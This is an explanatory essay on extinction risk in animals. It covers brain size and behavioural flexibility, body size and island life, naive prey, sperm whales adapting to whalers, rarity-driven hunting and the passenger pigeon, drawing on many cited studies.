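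Geologists are confident that oxygen rose in the air at about that time, because certain patterns of sulphur isotopes that form only where there is almost no oxygen disappear from the rocks. But nobody can count the species that were lost, because microbes left few identifiable fossils. Oxygen also rose over millions of years, which gave some microbes time to evolve defences and others time to retreat into mud and deep water, where similar organisms still live. People sometimes call this the first mass extinction, which is plausible, but they infer it from what oxygen does to cells rather than from any record of species dying out.

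### Does intelligence help at all?

Intelligence does seem to help birds and mammals settle in new places. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues compared more than 600 releases of birds outside their native range. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to found a lasting population. Observers had also tended to report more new ways of feeding in these species, and the analysis suggested that this inventiveness explained much of their success. In 2008 Sol's team found that larger-brained mammals also did better in new places, after allowing for life history and how closely the species were related.

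These studies measure whether animals settle in a new place, not whether they wipe out the animals already there. A colony of parrots in a city park counts as a success even if it harms no other species. People also chose which animals to release and how many, and larger releases generally do better. The results support the modest claim that a flexible bird or mammal has a better chance of surviving long enough to do harm.

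Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, note that invasive species typically have large brains, but that domestic animals probably have smaller brains than their wild relatives. The cat doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because feral cats descend from domestic ones and threaten more species than any other introduced predator does.

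Dembitzer and colleagues also mention the hypothesis that dingoes, the wild dogs of Australia, outcompeted the thylacine, a dog-like marsupial predator, and the Tasmanian devil partly because dingoes had larger brains. Dingoes reached Australia roughly 3,500 years ago, and both marsupials disappeared from the mainland within several centuries. Both survived in Tasmania, which dingoes never reached.

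The timing and the thylacine's survival in Tasmania make it reasonable to suspect the dingo, but they are weak evidence that the dingo's brain mattered. Measurements of old bones suggest that dingoes were heavier than female thylacines and so could have killed them directly. Dingoes can also hunt in packs. At about the same time, the number of people on the mainland was growing and the climate was becoming less reliable. Dembitzer and colleagues did not test the hypothesis, and a single replacement can't separate the effect of brain size from these other factors. Comparing many cases in which one predator replaced another would be much more useful.

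### What is different about humans

Since a fungus and a snail can wipe out other species, human intelligence must matter for something more specific than the ability to cause an extinction. One difference is that humans have wiped out a wider range of species. As far as researchers have seen, the chytrid fungus directly kills only amphibians, and 97% of the species that cats eat weigh less than 5 kg. Humans have wiped out flightless birds heavier than a person and probably most of the world's largest land animals. They have also wiped out many small species through the predators and diseases they carried.

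Humans have also reached nearly every part of the world on their own. Surveys of 134 countries have found the chytrid fungus in 93, and cats live on islands in every ocean, but people helped spread both across much of that range. Cyanobacteria spread across the planet without help, but took far longer.

People differ most clearly from the other killers in how quickly they adjust. Most of the others can't reach everywhere their victims live. The chytrid fungus dies when it dries out, so frogs with large ranges often have some populations in places that don't suit it. On Guam, birds had refuges from the snake in the savanna and on concrete and metal structures in towns. One white-shelled *Partula* snail survives on Tahiti at sunny forest edges, where the wolfsnail would overheat or dry out. These refuges can last until the killer evolves a way to reach them, which may take thousands of generations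 or never happen.

People can find a way into a refuge much faster. Before the 1860s, whalers rarely caught blue whales, which swam too fast for rowing boats and sank when they died. Steam-powered boats, explosive harpoons and pumps that filled the carcasses with air solved both problems within a few decades. A blue whale can live for 80 years or more, so some that had been safe from whalers when young were still alive when whalers began using the new boats to hunt them.

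## Which species survive human expansion?

People eventually reach most animals, but some kinds have fared much worse than others. About a quarter of mammal species are at risk of extinction, according to Jono and Pavoine's *Threat Diversity Will Erode Mammalian Phylogenetic Diversity in the Near Future* (2012). Svenning and colleagues put the share at about 47% among living mammals of 10 kg or more. Size is one of several traits, apart from intelligence, that help predict which species survive.

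### Size and speed of breeding

Large animals give hunters more meat for the same effort. They also need more land to feed themselves, so a forest or island holds fewer of them, and they usually breed slowly. A population that can grow by 5% a year takes just over two years to recover from a loss of 10%, while one that can double in a year takes about eight weeks.

In a 2026 analysis of vertebrates that live only on islands, Zhang and colleagues found that larger mammals, reptiles and birds tended to be at greater risk of extinction. They scored each species from 0 (Least Concern) to 5 (Extinct) and compared the scores with the animals' traits, allowing for how closely the species were related. For each standard deviation increase in body mass, on a logarithmic scale, scores were higher by 0.43 points in mammals, 0.27 in reptiles and 0.24 in birds. Amphibians showed no such pattern, perhaps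 because people collect the largest ones while disease and the loss of tiny patches of habitat threaten the smallest.

The team had too little data on generation length to include it, so body mass may partly stand in for slow breeding. In 2000, Purvis, Gittleman and Cowlishaw had examined body mass and slow breeding separately in carnivores and primates. Slow breeding, sparse populations and small ranges were each associated with a higher risk of extinction, and the traits the researchers identified explained nearly half the variation in risk between declining species. Much of the rest came from human pressures that affect species regardless of their biology.

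### Range, habitat and diet

A widespread species usually has some populations beyond the reach of any one new road, fire or introduced predator. Zhang and colleagues found that range size and the number of habitats a species uses were the most consistent predictors of risk for island birds, mammals, reptiles and amphibians alike.

A small range is itself a Red List criterion, so the team repeated the analysis without the 5,794 species listed on such grounds. Small ranges were still associated with higher extinction risk. The link between habitat and risk also held, though it was weak in mammals.

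That check doesn't show whether a species' range was small before people put pressure on it. Jono and Pavoine note that people may already have shrunk the ranges of most threatened mammals. If so, a small range is a result of human pressure and does little to explain why the species was vulnerable. The problem is less serious on small islands, where the sea limited the range long before people came.

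An animal that eats many foods can switch when people remove one of them. Creighton and Nunn (2023), in *Explaining the primate extinction crisis*, compared 446 primate species and found that omnivores tended to be at lower risk. About 90% of primates depend on forest cover, according to *Chocolate Bushbabies*, a 2026 study of cocoa farms as a habitat for galagos in Ghana. These small nocturnal primates may be able to live among planted trees where species more dependent on forest could not.

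Meat-eaters can lose fewer animals than most plant-eaters before dying out, since a given area supports far fewer of them. *Mammal extinctions and the increasing isolation of humans* compared 1,251 mammals and found that extinction risk rose from herbivores through omnivores to carnivores. Risk also rose with body mass across the whole sample, but not among its 92 primates.

### Life on islands

Among land vertebrates, 34% of species that live only on islands are threatened, compared with 19% of other species. Island species have small ranges. Over many generations without mainland predators, they have also tended to have fewer young and to lose defences such as flight. These changes did them little harm until people arrived with rats, cats and dogs.

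Even so, some groups of island species are much more threatened than others. All 21 island species in the main lemur family are threatened, compared with 70 of the 206 in the rat and mouse family, which is significantly fewer than Zhang and colleagues expected from the rate among all island mammals. Lemurs are larger, breed more slowly and mostly need forest, all traits that predict risk elsewhere. The comparison can't show which of these traits matters most, because the two families differ in all of them.

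### Each threat has its own victims

Hunting, logging and farming harm different animals. In *How species respond to multiple extinction threats*, Isaac and Cowlishaw (2004) measured how primate populations declined locally under each threat. A species' response to one threat did not predict its response to the others.

| Threat | Primates most at risk |
|---|---|
| Hunting | large-bodied species |
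| Logging | species with low ecological flexibility and, in Jono and Pavoine's account of the work, larger ranges |
| Farming | species that live in the canopy and eat little fruit |

Hunters have good reason to prefer large monkeys, since a shot costs about the same whatever the animal's size. *Primates in peril*, a 2018 review, reports that commercial hunting has wiped out spider monkeys and woolly monkeys in parts of the Brazilian Amazon. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, hunters take almost every kind of primate, even the talapoin, the smallest monkey there. They rarely hunt the tiny nocturnal species, which are hard to catch and provide hardly any meat.

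Logging often leaves a forest standing but changes its trees and food, so an animal that can change its habits has a better chance of staying. Farming may remove the canopy altogether, which especially harms animals that rarely come to the ground. Isaac and Cowlishaw linked large ranges to decline under logging, although a large range normally protects a species. They measured local decline, and a widespread monkey can disappear from one logged forest after another and still survive elsewhere.

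Jono and Pavoine cite research that found a similar split among hoofed mammals. Slow breeding raised the extinction risk for hunted species, while the risk for those not hunted depended more on the region's economic development. The effect of climate also varies by region. Scimex's *Which primates are most at risk of extinction and why?*, which summarises a 2024 analysis, reports that unpredictable rainfall seemed to raise the risk for primates in Central and South America but lower it in Africa and Madagascar.

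These differences may explain why some studies find no useful predictors. Matthew Gibbons and Alexander Harcourt studied primates in small forest fragments and found no significant relationship between extinction risk and traits such as how much habitat a species needs, how fast it breeds and how specialised it is, according to Mongabay's *What types of primates are most prone to extinction* (2009). A fragment can expose its animals to hunters, loggers and farmers at once, and a trait that helps against one of them may be useless against another.

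Jono and Pavoine argue that the number of threats a species faces matters more than their type. Across 4,423 mammals, the number of threats correlated with extinction risk at 0.62. The correlation fell to 0.10 when they left out species of Least Concern, so counting threats does little to separate a vulnerable species from a critically endangered one. The guanaco, a wild relative of the llama, faces ten kinds of threat but was listed as Least Concern because it is widespread, while a single threat can be enough to endanger a rodent that lives in one valley.

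*The Current Status of the World's Primates* found in 2021 that large primates tend to face more kinds of threat than small ones. Their size could therefore raise their risk in several ways, although the link is most obvious for hunting.

### Animals with no experience of people

An animal that has never met people may not run from them. Ecologists call such animals naive prey, and naivety is one proposed reason Africa kept more of its large mammals than the Americas or Australia did. Early hominins were presumably poor hunters at first. African animals that kept away from them would have had more surviving young, and this wariness could have spread as hunting slowly improved. Elsewhere, many animals first met people who already had good weapons and knew how to hunt in groups.

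Svenning and colleagues say nobody knows what form such an adaptation took. It could have been fear, but some animals that people hunt heavily today have become smaller or begun to reproduce more, which would also help a population withstand hunting.

Field tests in places where predators are returning show how fast prey can lose and regain their caution. *Recolonizing carnivores and naive prey* (Berger, Swenson and Persson, 2001) compared moose in Scandinavia and around Yellowstone, where bears and wolves were coming back after 50 to 130 years, with moose in Alaska, where the predators had never left. The researchers played wolf howls and other sounds through loudspeakers, put out the scent of wolves and grizzly bears, and sometimes wore a moose suit to get close.

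Alaskan moose often stopped feeding or took up a defensive posture when they detected signs of predators. Moose from places without predators were six times less likely to recognise these signs, according to the Wildlife Conservation Society's *Yellowstone moose have lost some spring in their step* (2001). In Scandinavia, returning bears killed adult moose unfamiliar with predators at disproportionately high rates. But mothers near Yellowstone that had lost calves to predators became five times more sensitive to wolf calls, and Berger's team concluded that moose could adjust within one generation.

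In *Carnivore Repatriation And Holarctic Prey*, Berger (2007) extended the tests to caribou, elk and bison at 19 sites across the north. On Greenland and Svalbard, which have no large land carnivores, caribou were less alert and less ready to flee. Around Yellowstone, where predators were returning, elk and moose had become about as wary of them as elk in Siberia and moose in Alaska, which had always lived with predators.

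If large animals generally learn this fast, naivety would have lasted too briefly to explain extinctions that took thousands of years. Suppose a herd of 10,000 can grow by 5% a year, and hunters kill 20% of it each year while the animals are naive. After five years about 4,400 are left. If the animals then learn to keep away and hunters can kill only 4% a year, the herd slowly recovers. It dies out only if hunters keep killing animals faster than they breed, and in that case the early naivety only makes the extinction happen sooner. Five years of naivety could do far more harm to a small island population.

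But the moose had an advantage over animals meeting people for the first time. Their ancestors had long lived with wolves and bears, and Berger suggested that they already had the means to avoid predators. He warned that the results may not apply to predators from elsewhere. Lost fear also doesn't always return so easily. Suraci (2017) played recordings of cougars and bears to raccoons in an area that had lost both predators, and the raccoons fed for as long as they did when they heard seals.

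An animal also has to survive an encounter with a predator to learn from it. The moose mothers learned because they survived attacks that killed their calves. When a hunter kills a lone adult, the other animals learn nothing from its death. A slow or flightless animal may recognise the danger and still be unable to escape.

Asia's large animals have declined despite evolving alongside hominins. Hominins reached China well over a million years ago, yet elephants, rhinoceroses and tigers have lost much of their range there in recent millennia, and a species of water buffalo, a wild relative of the horse and a species of gibbon have died out. This shared history may have helped animals cope with small bands of hunters, but it gave them little protection from growing human populations that also cleared land for farming.

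### The filter of earlier losses

Africa's mammals may also seem hardy because the most vulnerable species had already died out. Suppose two regions each start with 100 species, 40 vulnerable and 60 hardy. Early hunters wipe out 30 of the vulnerable species in one region. Much later, new people reach both regions and wipe out half of the remaining vulnerable species and 5% of the hardy ones. The region with the earlier losses now loses 8 of its remaining 70 species, or 11%, while the other loses 23 of its 100, or 23%. The first region looks about twice as resilient, although it has lost 38 species in all and the other has lost 23.

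The spread of hominins may have wiped out many giant tortoises. They are slow and easy to catch, and hominins have eaten tortoises for a very long time. Svenning and colleagues report that the largest species disappeared first in Africa, during the Early Pleistocene, and soon afterwards in mainland Eurasia. Severe losses in Australia and the Americas came much later, followed by those on many islands. This order fits the spread of hominins well. The evidence that hominins caused the decline of Africa's large plant-eaters is weaker, since Cantalapiedra and colleagues traced that decline mainly to the slow formation of new species.

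Similar filters may be at work today. Zhang and colleagues found that amphibians, unlike the other three classes, are at no greater risk on islands than elsewhere. They suggest that amphibians in both places have already lost their most sensitive species, although diseases that strike islands and continents alike could produce the same result. Jono and Pavoine likewise think farming and towns seem to threaten fewer mammals in the Northern Hemisphere partly because many of the species vulnerable to them have already disappeared there.

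Surviving one kind of threat gives species little protection against a new kind. If hunters have removed the large primates from a forest, the remaining species will probably withstand more hunting, but Isaac and Cowlishaw's results give no reason to expect them to withstand farming.

Fossils could help show whether African animals adapted to hominins or whether Africa only lost its vulnerable species. If animals adapted, surviving lineages should show changes such as smaller bodies or earlier breeding as hunting intensified. If only the vulnerable species died out, the survivors could look much as they had before. The changes would have to be dated precisely enough to rule out climate as the cause, since it also affects body size.

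Comparisons based on the Red List have the same problem, because the list covers only extinctions since 1500. Zhang and colleagues' analysis therefore leaves out New Zealand's moa and Madagascar's elephant birds, which were among the largest birds ever to live on islands. Leaving them out probably makes large size look less dangerous for island birds than it has been.

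## Does being intelligent protect a species from extinction?

Intelligence could either help or hurt a species' chances of survival. A clever animal may find new food or avoid a hunter when its surroundings change. But a large brain takes a lot of energy and time to grow, so large-brained species tend to breed slowly and recover slowly from losses. Studies of ice-age mammals, living mammals and birds disagree about which effect is stronger.

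### What a large brain gives and costs

Flexible behaviour may protect animals from shocks that would otherwise kill them, an effect biologists call the cognitive buffer. If the idea is right, adults of larger-brained species should survive better. According to the review *Behavioral flexibility*, Daniel Sol and colleagues found that birds with large brains for their body mass had lower adult death rates, even after the researchers allowed for body mass and social structure.

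An adult human's brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses nearly 20% of its energy. Manuela González-Suárez, who studies extinction risk, told Inside Science that energy used by a large brain is not available for reproduction. Large-brained species therefore often have fewer young, carry them for longer and wean them later. *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation using phylogenetic multiple imputations* found that litter size was the only trait clearly linked to brain size among marsupials. An experiment with guppies gives more direct evidence that larger brains reduce reproduction, because the researchers changed brain size by selective breeding. The large-brained lines had 19% fewer offspring than the small-brained ones.

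Larger-brained mammals also tend to live at lower densities. The British Ecological Society's *Survival of the thickest* compares the Barbary macaque with the siamang, a gibbon with the same average weight and diet. The macaque has a 95 g brain and lives at about 36 animals per square kilometre, while the siamang has a 123 g brain and lives at 14. Two species can differ for many reasons, but the pattern was also strong across primates and meat-eating mammals.

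### Brain size and the ice-age extinctions

Dembitzer and colleagues tested whether larger brains helped mammals survive the late Quaternary extinctions. They compared the braincases of 291 living species with those of 50 species that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, and fitted this line:

log₁₀(brain volume) = a + b × log₁₀(body mass)

The value of *a* was −0.93 for living species and −1.19 for extinct ones. The scale is logarithmic, so this gap of 0.26 means that living species had brains about 10^0.26, or 1.8, times as large as those of extinct species of the same weight. The team puts the difference at 83%. It fell to 53% when they accounted for each animal's order (a broad group such as carnivores or primates), and to 14% when they corrected for shared ancestry across the whole family tree. All three figures are adjusted for body mass.

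An invented example shows how the difference can shrink so much. Suppose one order has ten species with brains of 100 units and loses one of them, while another has ten species of the same body size with brains of 50 units and loses nine. The survivors' brains average 95 units and the extinct species' brains average 55, a difference of 73%. But within each order, the survivors and the extinct species had brains of the same size. The first order might have lost fewer species because of its larger brains, or because it lived somewhere safer.

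The real data have a similar pattern. Ground sloths, giant relatives of armadillos, large Australian marsupials and an extinct South American group of hoofed mammals had the smallest brains for their size, and almost none of their large species survived. Among anteaters and their relatives, the largest extinct species in the sample weighed about 4.6 tonnes, 192 times as much as the largest survivor. Among elephants and their relatives, which have large brains, the largest extinct species weighed only 2.8 times as much as the largest living one.

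Ground sloths inherited their small brains from common ancestors, so ten species of them don't count as ten independent tests of whether small brains make extinction more likely. They also lived in the Americas, where large animals had no experience of people. Correcting for ancestry gives such repeated cases less weight, but it may also hide part of a real effect, because small brains could have caused whole orders to die out. The 14% figure for the contribution of brain size is still safer, because it depends less on a few groups that differed in many other ways.

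Body mass predicted which species died out much better than brain volume did. A model with mass and ancestry had an R² of 0.81, and adding brain volume raised it to 0.84. The larger model was clearly better even after a penalty for its extra complexity, so brain size seems to have mattered somewhat. The team found no difference in how fast brains had evolved in the surviving and extinct species, which suggests that the survivors already had larger brains before the crisis rather than evolving them in response to it.

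### Large-brained mammals today

Among living mammals, greater intelligence seems to go with a higher risk of extinction. In *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* (2016), Eric Abelson found that species with larger brains relative to their body size were at greater risk, especially if their bodies were small. He studied several hundred living species, according to Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*. An analysis he had presented at a conference suggested the opposite, according to Scientific American's *Mostly the Big-Brained Survive*, so the result may depend on the species and methods chosen.

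In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) investigated why large-brained species might be at risk. They compared 474 mammal species using path analysis, which separates a trait's direct effect from effects that pass through other traits. For example, if a given increase in brain size lengthened pregnancy by 0.4 units, and each extra unit raised extinction risk by 0.2, the indirect effect of brain size through pregnancy would be 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Any remaining effect, such as a benefit from clever behaviour, would appear as a direct link between brain size and risk.

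Their models included body mass, so they too tested relative brain size. Larger brains went with longer pregnancies and later weaning, both of which went with higher risk. The team found no direct effect of brain size across the whole sample, but the estimate was very imprecise. In a separate check it was 0.41, with a plausible range from −1.07 to 2.11, so a substantial benefit from intelligence remains possible. It is more certain that any such benefit was too small to show up against the added risk from breeding slowly.

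The kind of threat also mattered. Among 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, those with longer pregnancies and later weaning were more vulnerable. Among 40 species that face habitat loss but not exploitation, none of the traits had a clear effect, but only 11 of those species were threatened, which is too few to rule out an effect of breeding speed.

The newest study is less convincing. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* (Asanbe, 2026) analysed 314 species and found that brain mass was the most consistent predictor of risk across threats. It used absolute brain mass and treated body mass as a separate predictor. A model that includes both shows how brain mass relates to risk among animals of equal body mass, but in a model with only brain mass, a species may appear vulnerable simply because it is large.

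It is unclear which of these Asanbe's models did. He used the variance inflation factor to exclude combinations of traits that overlapped too much. For two predictors, this factor equals 1/(1 − R²), so his limit of 2 allows an R² of no more than 0.5. In Dembitzer's data, body mass predicted 86% of the variation in brain volume, which gives a factor of about 7. Brain and body mass should therefore have failed the test together, yet Asanbe reports effects for both. He also reports a negative link between body mass and risk from farming, but interprets it as evidence that larger animals are at greater risk. The study supports the general idea that large-brained mammals are vulnerable, but it can't show that relative brain size is the reason.

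### Why the past and present might differ

Abelson thinks human pressure has changed how brain size affects extinction risk. His later study of carnivores over 40 million years found that doubling brain size was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction for most species, though not for the largest tenth, according to UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*. A clever animal may have had more chances to escape early hunters with spears than it has to escape modern logging. ScienceAlert quotes him as saying there is "no cognitive solution" for mammals in a forest that people are bulldozing.

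Earlier extinctions may have filtered out many small-brained species here too, leaving a larger share of large-brained ones among those still vulnerable. The past and present studies also measure different outcomes. Dembitzer's team compared survivors with extinct species, while the studies of living mammals used Red List categories. A large-brained species could be more likely to decline than its relatives but less likely to go extinct.

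### Birds that try new things

Brain size is an indirect measure of flexible behaviour, so Sol and colleagues studied the behaviour itself. They used more than 3,800 published reports of wild birds eating new foods or finding new ways to get food. In New Zealand, for example, great cormorants timed their fishing to ferry movements and caught fish confused by the propeller currents.

Among 8,641 bird species, those with at least one reported innovation were at lower risk of extinction. Among the 1,248 species in the analysis that had innovated, those that innovated more were also at lower risk. These results held after the researchers allowed for body size, generation length, diet and habitat. Rare birds give observers fewer chances to see new behaviour, which could make threatened species look less inventive than they are. The researchers corrected for research effort, and most results held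 when they left out little-studied birds.

Innovation reduced the effect of habitat destruction, since a bird that loses its usual food may find another, but it didn't seem to protect birds from hunting or invasive species. Sol adds in McGill University's *Innovative birds are less vulnerable to extinction* that the most innovative species have longer generations, which makes them more vulnerable to hunting.

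This isn't direct evidence about brain size, absolute or relative. In tests of 203 birds from 15 species of perching birds, *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* found that species better at reaching hidden food innovated more in the wild and had larger brains. Performance in tests of learning and self-control was linked to neither. But *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found no correlation between innovation and brain size across 144 introduced species, so a study of innovation can't be used as a substitute for a study of brain size.

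A large brain may also limit reproduction less in birds than in mammals. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues suggest that in bird species with helpless chicks, a large brain need not reduce the number of young, because other birds help the mother feed them. If so, birds could gain from flexible behaviour without losing as much of their ability to recover as mammals do.

### Why great apes are in danger

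Every great ape species except humans is threatened. The IUCN lists five of the seven as Critically Endangered and the other two as Endangered.

| Species | Red List status | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| Western gorilla | Critically Endangered | hunting, Ebola, forest loss |
| Eastern gorilla | Critically Endangered | hunting, forest loss, mining and armed conflict |
| Chimpanzee | Endangered | hunting, forest loss, disease |
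| Bonobo | Endangered | hunting, forest loss |
| Bornean orangutan | Critically Endangered | forest clearance, fire, hunting |
| Sumatran orangutan | Critically Endangered | forest clearance, killing in conflicts over crops |
| Tapanuli orangutan | Critically Endangered | forest loss from farming and industry, hunting, a tiny range |

A female orangutan typically has her first baby at about 15 and another every seven or eight years. If she gives birth at 15, 23, 31 and 39, she has four young, about two of them daughters. If a hunter kills her at 25, she has had only two, and the younger is still a dependent infant that will probably die without her. The older one may survive, but there is only an even chance that it is a daughter who can replace her. Orangutans' ability to learn to find new fruit cannot make up for such losses if they happen often.

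Apes are poor evidence that intelligence itself causes extinction, because they share much of their ancestry and are all large, slow-breeding animals that depend mainly on forests. Their extinction risk doesn't closely follow their intelligence either. Chimpanzees score well above gorillas on the field measure of general ability, but they are in a less severe Red List category. Their much wider range could easily explain why they are less threatened.

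Gonzalez-Voyer's team found that primates with larger brains were at greater risk of extinction even after allowing for pregnancy, weaning and population density. It isn't clear why. Large-brained primates might appeal more to hunters and traders, or depend more on intact forest. Path analysis can't distinguish between such explanations unless the model includes them.

### How sperm whales responded to whalers

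Nineteenth-century American whalers hunted sperm whales by rowing up to them and throwing harpoons by hand. In *Adaptation of sperm whales to open-boat whalers*, Whitehead, Smith and Rendell used logbooks to study what happened when whalers first reached different parts of the North Pacific. The logbooks covered 77,749 days of searching, and whalers sighted sperm whales on 2,405 of them. On days with sightings, the average number of whales harpooned fell by about 58%, mostly in the first few years.

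The researchers considered whether the first crews were better than later ones. But outside the North Pacific, early arrivals and later ones had similar success, processing 0.80 and 0.77 whales per sighting day. The researchers also considered whether whalers had quickly killed the easiest targets. That model came near the data only if 2.2% of whales were struck at every sighting and the rest had just a 1.6% chance of being struck each time. Even then, the drop it predicted was too gradual.

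Whales could also have learned from their own encounters, or from other whales. Female sperm whales and their young live in family units of about ten, and two units often travel together for a week or two. If only units that had met whalers knew how to respond, the share of experienced units after *T* years would be

1 − e^(−0.114T)

If an inexperienced unit could also follow an experienced one travelling with it, the share of groups able to respond would be

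1 − e^(−0.237T)

After five years, the first formula gives 44% and the second 69%. The faster spread fitted the logbooks better than the other explanations, with an adjusted R² of 0.40, against 0.28 each for learning within units and the loss of easy targets.

The sperm whales' new behaviour may have been as simple as abandoning their defence against killer whales. When killer whales attack, sperm whales often gather at the surface and fight back with their jaws and tails. The same response made them easy for whalers to harpoon. Whalers wrote that the whales began to flee upwind, warn each other and attack boats. Deep dives would also have helped them escape.

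Nobody recorded one whale teaching another, and Whitehead and colleagues accept that several weaker causes together might have produced the fall. Still, social learning is a good explanation for how whales that had never met whalers could have become harder to catch so soon, because they could have learned from whales that had survived an encounter.

### When behaviour can't keep pace

Flexible behaviour saves a slow-breeding population only if it keeps losses below the rate at which the population can grow. Suppose a flexible species can grow by 4% a year and a less flexible one by 12%. A new threat then kills 10% of the less flexible animals each year but only 5% of the flexible ones. The less flexible species still grows by 2% a year, while the flexible one shrinks by 1% and loses half its population in about 69 years. If its behaviour cut losses to 3%, the flexible species would grow.

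Flexible behavior helps an animal most when a workable alternative exists and the animal can survive long enough to find it. A bird that learns to eat a new food may no longer need the old one, but an orangutan that learns to avoid people gains less if loggers then clear the forest where it hides. Social learning can spread a good response through a population within a few years, but only if the animals are able to carry it out.

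Learned habits can also stop animals from changing. *Integrating cultural dimensions in sperm whale (Physeter macrocephalus) conservation* describes killer whales off the Pacific coast of North America that learn from each other to prefer Chinook salmon. Their numbers have fallen as the salmon have become scarcer, even though other suitable prey is available. Male sperm whales off Alaska have learned from each other to take fish from fishing lines, which brings them into conflict with fishers.

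Engines let whalers catch blue whales, and they also made the defences that sperm whales had used against rowing boats much less useful. Whalers killed far more sperm whales in the twentieth century than in the days of open boats.

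## Do humans usually mean to drive species extinct?

Most of the extinctions people have caused were unintended. Farmers, builders and sailors destroyed some species while doing something else, and hunters destroyed others for meat, skins or money. Whaling companies, for instance, killed sperm whales for profit and had nothing to gain from running out of them. People have rarely tried to wipe out an entire species, and their attempts have often failed.

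### What kills species, and what shrinks them

Nobody keeps a record of motives, so researchers have to infer them from the causes of decline. The Red List has a code for animals that people kill as pests, but it groups this code with hunting, fishing and logging under "biological resource use". The large studies of causes don't report pest killing separately.

Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, ranked five causes of damage to living things, using 163 studies that compared at least two of them. They treated each comparison as a match between causes, so a cause couldn't rank highly just because many people had studied it. Changes in land and sea use, mainly for farming, came first. Direct exploitation, which covers fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade, came so close behind that the difference could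 be chance. Pollution was third, while climate change and invasive species had done significantly less damage than the top two. Nearly 30% of the comparisons went against this order, and in the oceans exploitation came first.

The causes of recorded extinctions rank differently. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes an analysis by Kristen Saban and John Wiens of 912 plant and animal species lost in the past 500 years. Nearly two-thirds of them lived only on islands, where invasive species were the most common cause, according to Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025). On continents, the main cause was habitat loss, and three-quarters of the extinctions were in rivers and lakes. Extinctions of plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare,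 localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) reports that 76% of the 102 genera lost since 1500 were also confined to islands.

The rankings differ partly because most of the studies behind the first ranking began no earlier than 1970, when many of the most vulnerable island species were already extinct. Those studies also measured shrinking populations and altered ecological communities, not just extinctions. Suppose rats reach an island and wipe out five bird species with 2,000 birds each, and farmers clear a tenth of a continental forest that holds 100 species with a million birds each. The rats have killed 10,000 birds and caused five extinctions, while the farmers have removed the homes of about ten million birds without causing any extinctions, at least for now.

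Many extinctions also have several causes. In *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, Peh and Bird (2026) examined 981 species that the Red List classes as Extinct or Extinct in the Wild. Invasive species were the sole cause for only 9% and at least a possible contributor for roughly another quarter. In those cases, hunting and logging were the most common other threat. The remaining 66% have no recorded link to invasive species, but this doesn't show that something else killed them because, according to Peh and Bird, the cause is known for only about a quarter of extinctions.

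Side effects of human activity can also make exploitation easier. *Circling the drain* describes rainforests in Veracruz, Mexico, where clearing land reduced the habitat of large animals and let poachers into places they couldn't reach before. The farmers who cleared the land could have caused this without wanting the animals dead.

Some species vanish before anyone knows they exist. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* reports that in 2005 researchers described six new mite species from the feathers of museum specimens of the Carolina parakeet, a North American bird long extinct by then. People had shot the parakeets partly to protect their crops, but nobody could have intended to destroy the mites.

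### Why hunters continue when animals become rare

Economists long expected hunting to stop short of extinction, because the last few animals would cost too much to find. For example, if catching one animal costs $100,000 divided by the number left, the cost rises from $1,000 when 100 are left to $10,000 when 10 are left. Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues argue in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* (2006) that this safeguard fails when people pay more for an animal because it is rare.

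| Animals left | Cost of catching one | Steady price | Price that rises with rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $200 | $2,500 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $200 | $30,000 |

Hunting becomes unprofitable at the steady price once fewer than 500 animals remain. At the rising price, it stays profitable down to the last animal, and each kill makes the next one more valuable. For that to happen, the price has to stay above the cost of finding the animals, so a small premium for rarity wouldn't be enough.

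*Rare Species Are Valued Big Time* suggests that this could happen in trophy hunting, collecting, traditional medicine and the trade in luxury goods and exotic pets. *A Human Taste for Rarity Spells Disaster for Endangered Species* (Gross, 2006) reports an estimate by Britain's Royal Society for the Protection of Birds that egg collectors target up to 30 of the country's most vulnerable species. The great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, is an older example. Hunters had killed most of them for meat, feathers and oil, but the men who killed the last known breeding pair, off Iceland in 1844, were collecting specimens for a dealer.

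Hunters can also wipe out a species that has no special value if more common prey supports them, as lizards supported Guam's snakes. In 2013 Trevor Branch and colleagues called this opportunistic exploitation. The common prey makes the trip worthwhile, and taking a rare animal on the way requires almost no extra effort. In the 1950s, Antarctic whalers lived mainly off fin whales but kept killing the much scarcer blue whales.

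*Primates in peril* reports a third possibility. When a species loses much of its range, the remaining animals may live as close together as before, so hunters can find them just as easily. A forest cut to a tenth of its original area may hold a tenth as many monkeys, but a hunter walking through it will meet as many in a day as before.

### The passenger pigeon

The passenger pigeon of North America may have been the most abundant bird in the world. It numbered about four billion in the nineteenth century, and the last one died in 1914. The birds' habit of nesting in enormous colonies explains the loss better than rising prices do, since hunters sold them in bulk as cheap meat. Even when few colonies remained, anyone who found one could kill thousands of birds at once. The telegraph spread news of each new colony, and railways carried hunters there and dead pigeons back to the cities.

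Hunting and the clearing of hardwood forests started the passenger pigeon's decline but may not have finished it. *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer*, which uses the bird's history as a model for treating tumours, argues that as the flocks shrank, they became less able to cope with predators, find food and locate nesting sites.

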